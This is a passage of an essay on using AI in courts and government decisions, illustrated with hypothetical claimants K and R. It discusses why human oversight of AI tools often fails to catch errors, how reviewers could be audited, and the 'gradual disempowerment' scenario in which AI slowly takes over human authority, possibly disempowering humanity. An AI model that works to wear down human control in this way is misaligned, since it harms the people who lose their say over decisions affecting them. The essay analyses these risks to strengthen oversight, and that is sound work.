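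A log of prompts and edits addresses secret delegation. Briggs explains that in Brazil, the court's system must automatically register a judge's use of AI, although judges may choose whether to mention it in their decisions. A fuller, timestamped log could show that a judge opened K's transcript, recorded a view and then asked for a draft. Colombia's Constitutional Court had only the judge's word that he had decided before he consulted ChatGPT. In Esquel, a log would probably have shown whether the AI shortened Richeri's reasoning or supplied it.

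Logs can't show what a judge was thinking, or whether the judge read a transcript that was open on the screen. They also threaten judicial independence, because if ministers or losing litigants could browse a judge's prompts, judges would stop asking candid questions or ask them on their own phones. A court could keep the logs sealed unless an appeal judge found specific evidence of delegation. The stray line in Payalef's judgment would have met that standard.

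A right to a fresh human decision is the last protection against errors that everyone else has missed. English courts already offer one in a very small area. When someone admits a debt online and asks for time to pay, software applies a formula to their finances and sets the instalments. Anyone dissatisfied can apply to a judge, who may reconsider the matter freely. Birss says that before the system went online, different parts of the court service had accidentally been using two formulas. The rules now include the formula, so automation made the process more consistent and open.

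A decision is "fresh" only if the second judge starts from the file, without the AI's summary. Otherwise, it may repeat the first mistake. If few people use the right, it costs little to provide but corrects few errors. Suppose a tool wrongly decides 50 of 1,000 claims and one in five of the people affected asks for a judge. Even if the judges correct all ten of those decisions, 40 wrong ones stand. People who are ill or frightened, or who speak little English, may be the least likely to ask.

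### Testing the tool and the people who check it

To audit summaries usefully, an auditor has to start with the files, which in K's case means reading the transcript and listing the facts that could affect the decision before checking whether the summary contains them. An auditor who read the summary first would, like the judge, have trouble noticing what it left out. At 72 minutes a transcript, auditing 400 summaries would take 480 hours. If 20 of them lacked something important, the true rate of such omissions would probably be between about 3% and 8%. The Home Office's checks can't provide this figure, because a missing fact doesn't make a summary fail.

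Audits go out of date when suppliers change their models. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes three rules for US agencies that would help. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A sufficiently important change to the model would require a new public process, as if the agency had amended a rule. Courts would no longer defer to agencies for their expertise alone, but would defer to those that had audited their tools against fixed standards.

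Caputo expects this to save effort overall, since one evaluation can serve many decisions. But K needs to know whether her own summary was wrong, and an average doesn't show that. If a court deferred to an agency because its tool had passed an audit, she might be worse off than before. An audit should affect how much a court trusts the tool in general, but it shouldn't stop the court from looking at her file.

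Institutions can test reviewers by planting errors in the material they review. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A court could mix closed or invented files into judges' ordinary work, cut a fact such as the father's illness from some of the summaries, and count how many judges noticed. Planting errors in live cases would be too dangerous, because a missed error could send someone back to persecution.

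Researchers used this method with doctors in the diagnostic trial described earlier, but courts don't appear to have tried it. It would take judges' time, and many would resent it. One judge's score would be unreliable, since a judge who catches 15 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate between about 50% and 90%. A court should therefore pool the results, which would also make the test less threatening to individual judges.

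### Green's objection to human oversight

Most of these safeguards assume that having a person check the AI helps. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring such checks can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. In his view, people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them.

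R's benefit case shows how this could happen. To defend its fraud score, the agency would have to explain why a brother's loan repayments look like fraud. Instead, it can say that a caseworker checks every flag. If R wrongly loses her payments, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the supplier can say that its software only gives advice.

Green sees promise in having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output. But his main proposal is to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

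The Dane County bail trial only partly answers Green. The judges did better than the tool alone, but it isn't clear that this was because they knew which recommendations to reject, the skill that oversight policies rely on. Oversight may also be worthwhile even if it catches few errors, because it gives R a named person who must hear about the loan and can act on it. That is a good reason to let R speak to someone, but it doesn't show that the score is fit to use.

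The most practical objection is the time and work required. Caputo describes how American administrative procedures have piled up until changing one number in an air quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. Requiring public approval for every AI tool could cause similar delays, and in the meantime people would continue to do the work, with errors of their own. Green's full process makes sense for R's score, which can cut off someone's income, but hardly for a program that finds duplicate papers. He still seems right on his main point, that an agency relying on human review to make a tool safe should have to show that the review works.

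### Classifying tasks by their effect

Even excellent safeguards wouldn't settle which decisions need a person. One view is that a task is decisional if it changes results, whatever it is called. K lost her appeal because of a summarising tool, and she has little reason to care that summarising is classed as administrative.

*John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026) gives this view some support. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, said he found the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem. AI can "assist" a judge in far less time than the judge needs to check its work, and the programs that lawyers use for research can also answer the question the judge has to decide. He predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 decisions would end up approving the machine's recommendations.

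The effect can't be seen in a single case, but a court could estimate the average effect by giving judges the tool in a random half of cases, as the bail trials did. A harder problem is that some clerical tasks, such as assigning judges to cases, have enormous effects, yet nobody thinks a judge should have to do them personally. The effect of a task is therefore a good guide to how thoroughly a court should test and disclose a tool, but not to who should do the work.

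### Small claims and long waits

Others would let AI decide minor claims outright, with a right to go to a judge. Vos (2026) predicted in an earlier speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, that "basic economics" would lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. In the August lecture he pointed out that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. He thought courts might start with largely mathematical questions, such as damages for personal injury. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reported that another English judge, Joanna Smith, told a conference there was "definitely scope" for AI in decisions about simple matters such as parking disputes.

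The best argument for letting a program decide is that delay harms people. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's £900 deposit, and she needs the money to rent her next flat. A correct ruling from a program this afternoon would help her much more than one from a judge in fourteen months. If she expects to wait that long, she may not sue at all. A program that made slightly more mistakes than a judge could still do more good, especially if the loser could quickly take the case to a judge.

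Delays may also get worse. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small claims because AI lets people without lawyers write a passable claim in minutes. Courts take far longer to read and decide each one. He doubts that taxpayers will pay for enough extra judges, and he thinks using AI for support tasks such as summaries won't save nearly enough time. If he is right, requiring a human decision on every claim could leave many people waiting years for one.

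Vos thinks machines should make judicial decisions only with the parties' fully informed consent, and that the courts would first need legislation. He stresses that a judgment differs from a government decision about a pension, because the court is a person's last chance to challenge such a decision. In April he said human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about basic rights, but in August he left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

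Consent is a limited safeguard. If a judge takes years and a machine takes minutes, a government could get people to choose the machine just by underfunding the courts. Vos himself expects acceptance to become "automatic". Even a small claim can matter a great deal, since £900 may be most of what a tenant has. The system for debt instalments is also a weak precedent for deposit disputes, because it replaced staff who applied a formula and had no discretion, whereas in a deposit dispute someone has to decide whether the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in.

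Vos acknowledges that most countries haven't yet built or tested the systems this would need. But if a tool proved reliable, both sides chose it after the dispute began, and either could still take the case to a judge quickly and for free, it would be hard to justify refusing to let them use it.

### What a machine couldn't give K

The opposite view is that some people are owed a human judge however accurate the machine is. Birss warns against basing the case for human judges on what machines can't do, because such predictions usually turn out wrong. According to Lee, he has also said that he wouldn't bet against AI becoming a better decision-maker in cases with very large amounts of data. He argues that a justice system must have people at its heart, including as decision-makers, and that being able to automate something isn't always a reason to do it.

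When a tribunal sends K back to her country, a person with authority over her has listened to her, could have been persuaded by her and has to answer for the result. That person has sworn to do justice and can sometimes show mercy. On this view, these things matter as well as the right legal answer, so a perfectly accurate machine would still wrong K, much as a court would wrong a guilty defendant by convicting him without a trial. Lawyers make related arguments about legitimacy. Vos thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he notes that some disagree. Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, warned that opaque AI decisions could undermine the values that make law legitimate (Sharp (2025), in *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*).

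This view has drawbacks. Other people wait while judges give each case their attention, and that attention can be very uneven. The Colombians in Miami who drew the strictest judge might have preferred a consistent machine. The argument also fails if the judge doesn't actually decide the case. Briggs asks whether people who expect a human judge would still be getting one if the judge only approved an AI's plan and reviewed its draft.

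His own guess is that the public might let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. He calls this a "democratic question", which the public should answer rather than judges. Drawing the line according to what a person could lose seems the best of the proposals, because it treats K's appeal very differently from a parking fine. But the public can choose only if they know there is a choice to make, and courts could hand over much of the work to AI before anyone asks the public.

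### Authority that leaves in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that could happen across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Officials, for example, can use discretion, question an order or refuse to carry it out. As AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that came from doing it, even if they keep the vote. Competition drives the process, because organisations that keep slower human methods lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and possibly extinction, a far larger claim than the evidence about courts could support.

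The mechanism is still easy to imagine in a tribunal. At first, judges use AI summaries to refresh their memory. This saves time, so the tribunal raises the number of appeals each judge must finish, and judges begin to read the summaries first. The clerks who prepared files leave, and the tribunal doesn't replace them. A few years later it introduces AI drafts and raises the target again. The law still names the judge as the decision-maker, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule, but a judge who wants to read K's whole file can no longer meet the target.

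In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it drove society by itself. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down and people who organise against it. The history of AI in courts and agencies partly supports this objection. The Home Office dropped its visa streaming tool after campaigners sued, and California's legislature voted to restrict arbitrators' use of AI. But people can resist only what they know about, and the tribunal's judges would not have told anyone that they had stopped reading the files.

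Another critique, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an AI that reliably served human interests might do better, and refusing to use it could be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't respond to problems as they emerge.

In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author replied that even AI representatives loyal to each person might not solve collective problems, though they were unsure. Judges could face such a problem, because any judge who refuses the tool falls behind the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The tribunal could respond in time only if someone noticed, which would require measuring the right things.

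### What a court could measure

A court can start with the override rate, the share of AI drafts whose result judges change, but it also needs independent readers to audit the drafts. Suppose the override rate falls from 12% to 4% in three years. If the readers find that only 3% of drafts reach the wrong result, the tool has probably improved. If they find that 10% do, judges are correcting at most 40% of the wrong results. The readers will disagree about some cases, particularly on credibility, so the court should use at least two for each file.

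Edit rates are easy to collect but easily misread. One judge might rewrite every sentence of a draft for style and leave its finding about K's delay untouched, while another might reverse the result by deleting "not" before "credible". A court should count changes to findings, reasons and results separately from changes to wording. It could also log how often judges open the source documents and how long they spend on a draft before signing it. It would be better to publish these figures for the whole court than for each judge, because judges who feared a bad personal score could make more cosmetic edits.

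The most revealing test would be for the court to withhold the tool in a random sample of cases every few months and compare the time, quality and results with the rest. This would show how far the tool affects outcomes and whether people can still work without it. Briggs doubts that judges who mostly review drafts would develop their skills, or even keep them. The danger is greatest for new judges, who may never have written a judgment unaided. The court should therefore collect the same figures before it introduces a tool, as a baseline. Some people in the sample would wait longer for a decision, but the court could keep the sample small.

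A court should also check whether it still has enough people to work without AI. A tribunal that has lost its clerks and set its targets on the assumption that AI does the reading couldn't manage without it, however skilled its judges. K might have a formal right to a fresh human decision, but nobody at the tribunal would have time to start again from her file.
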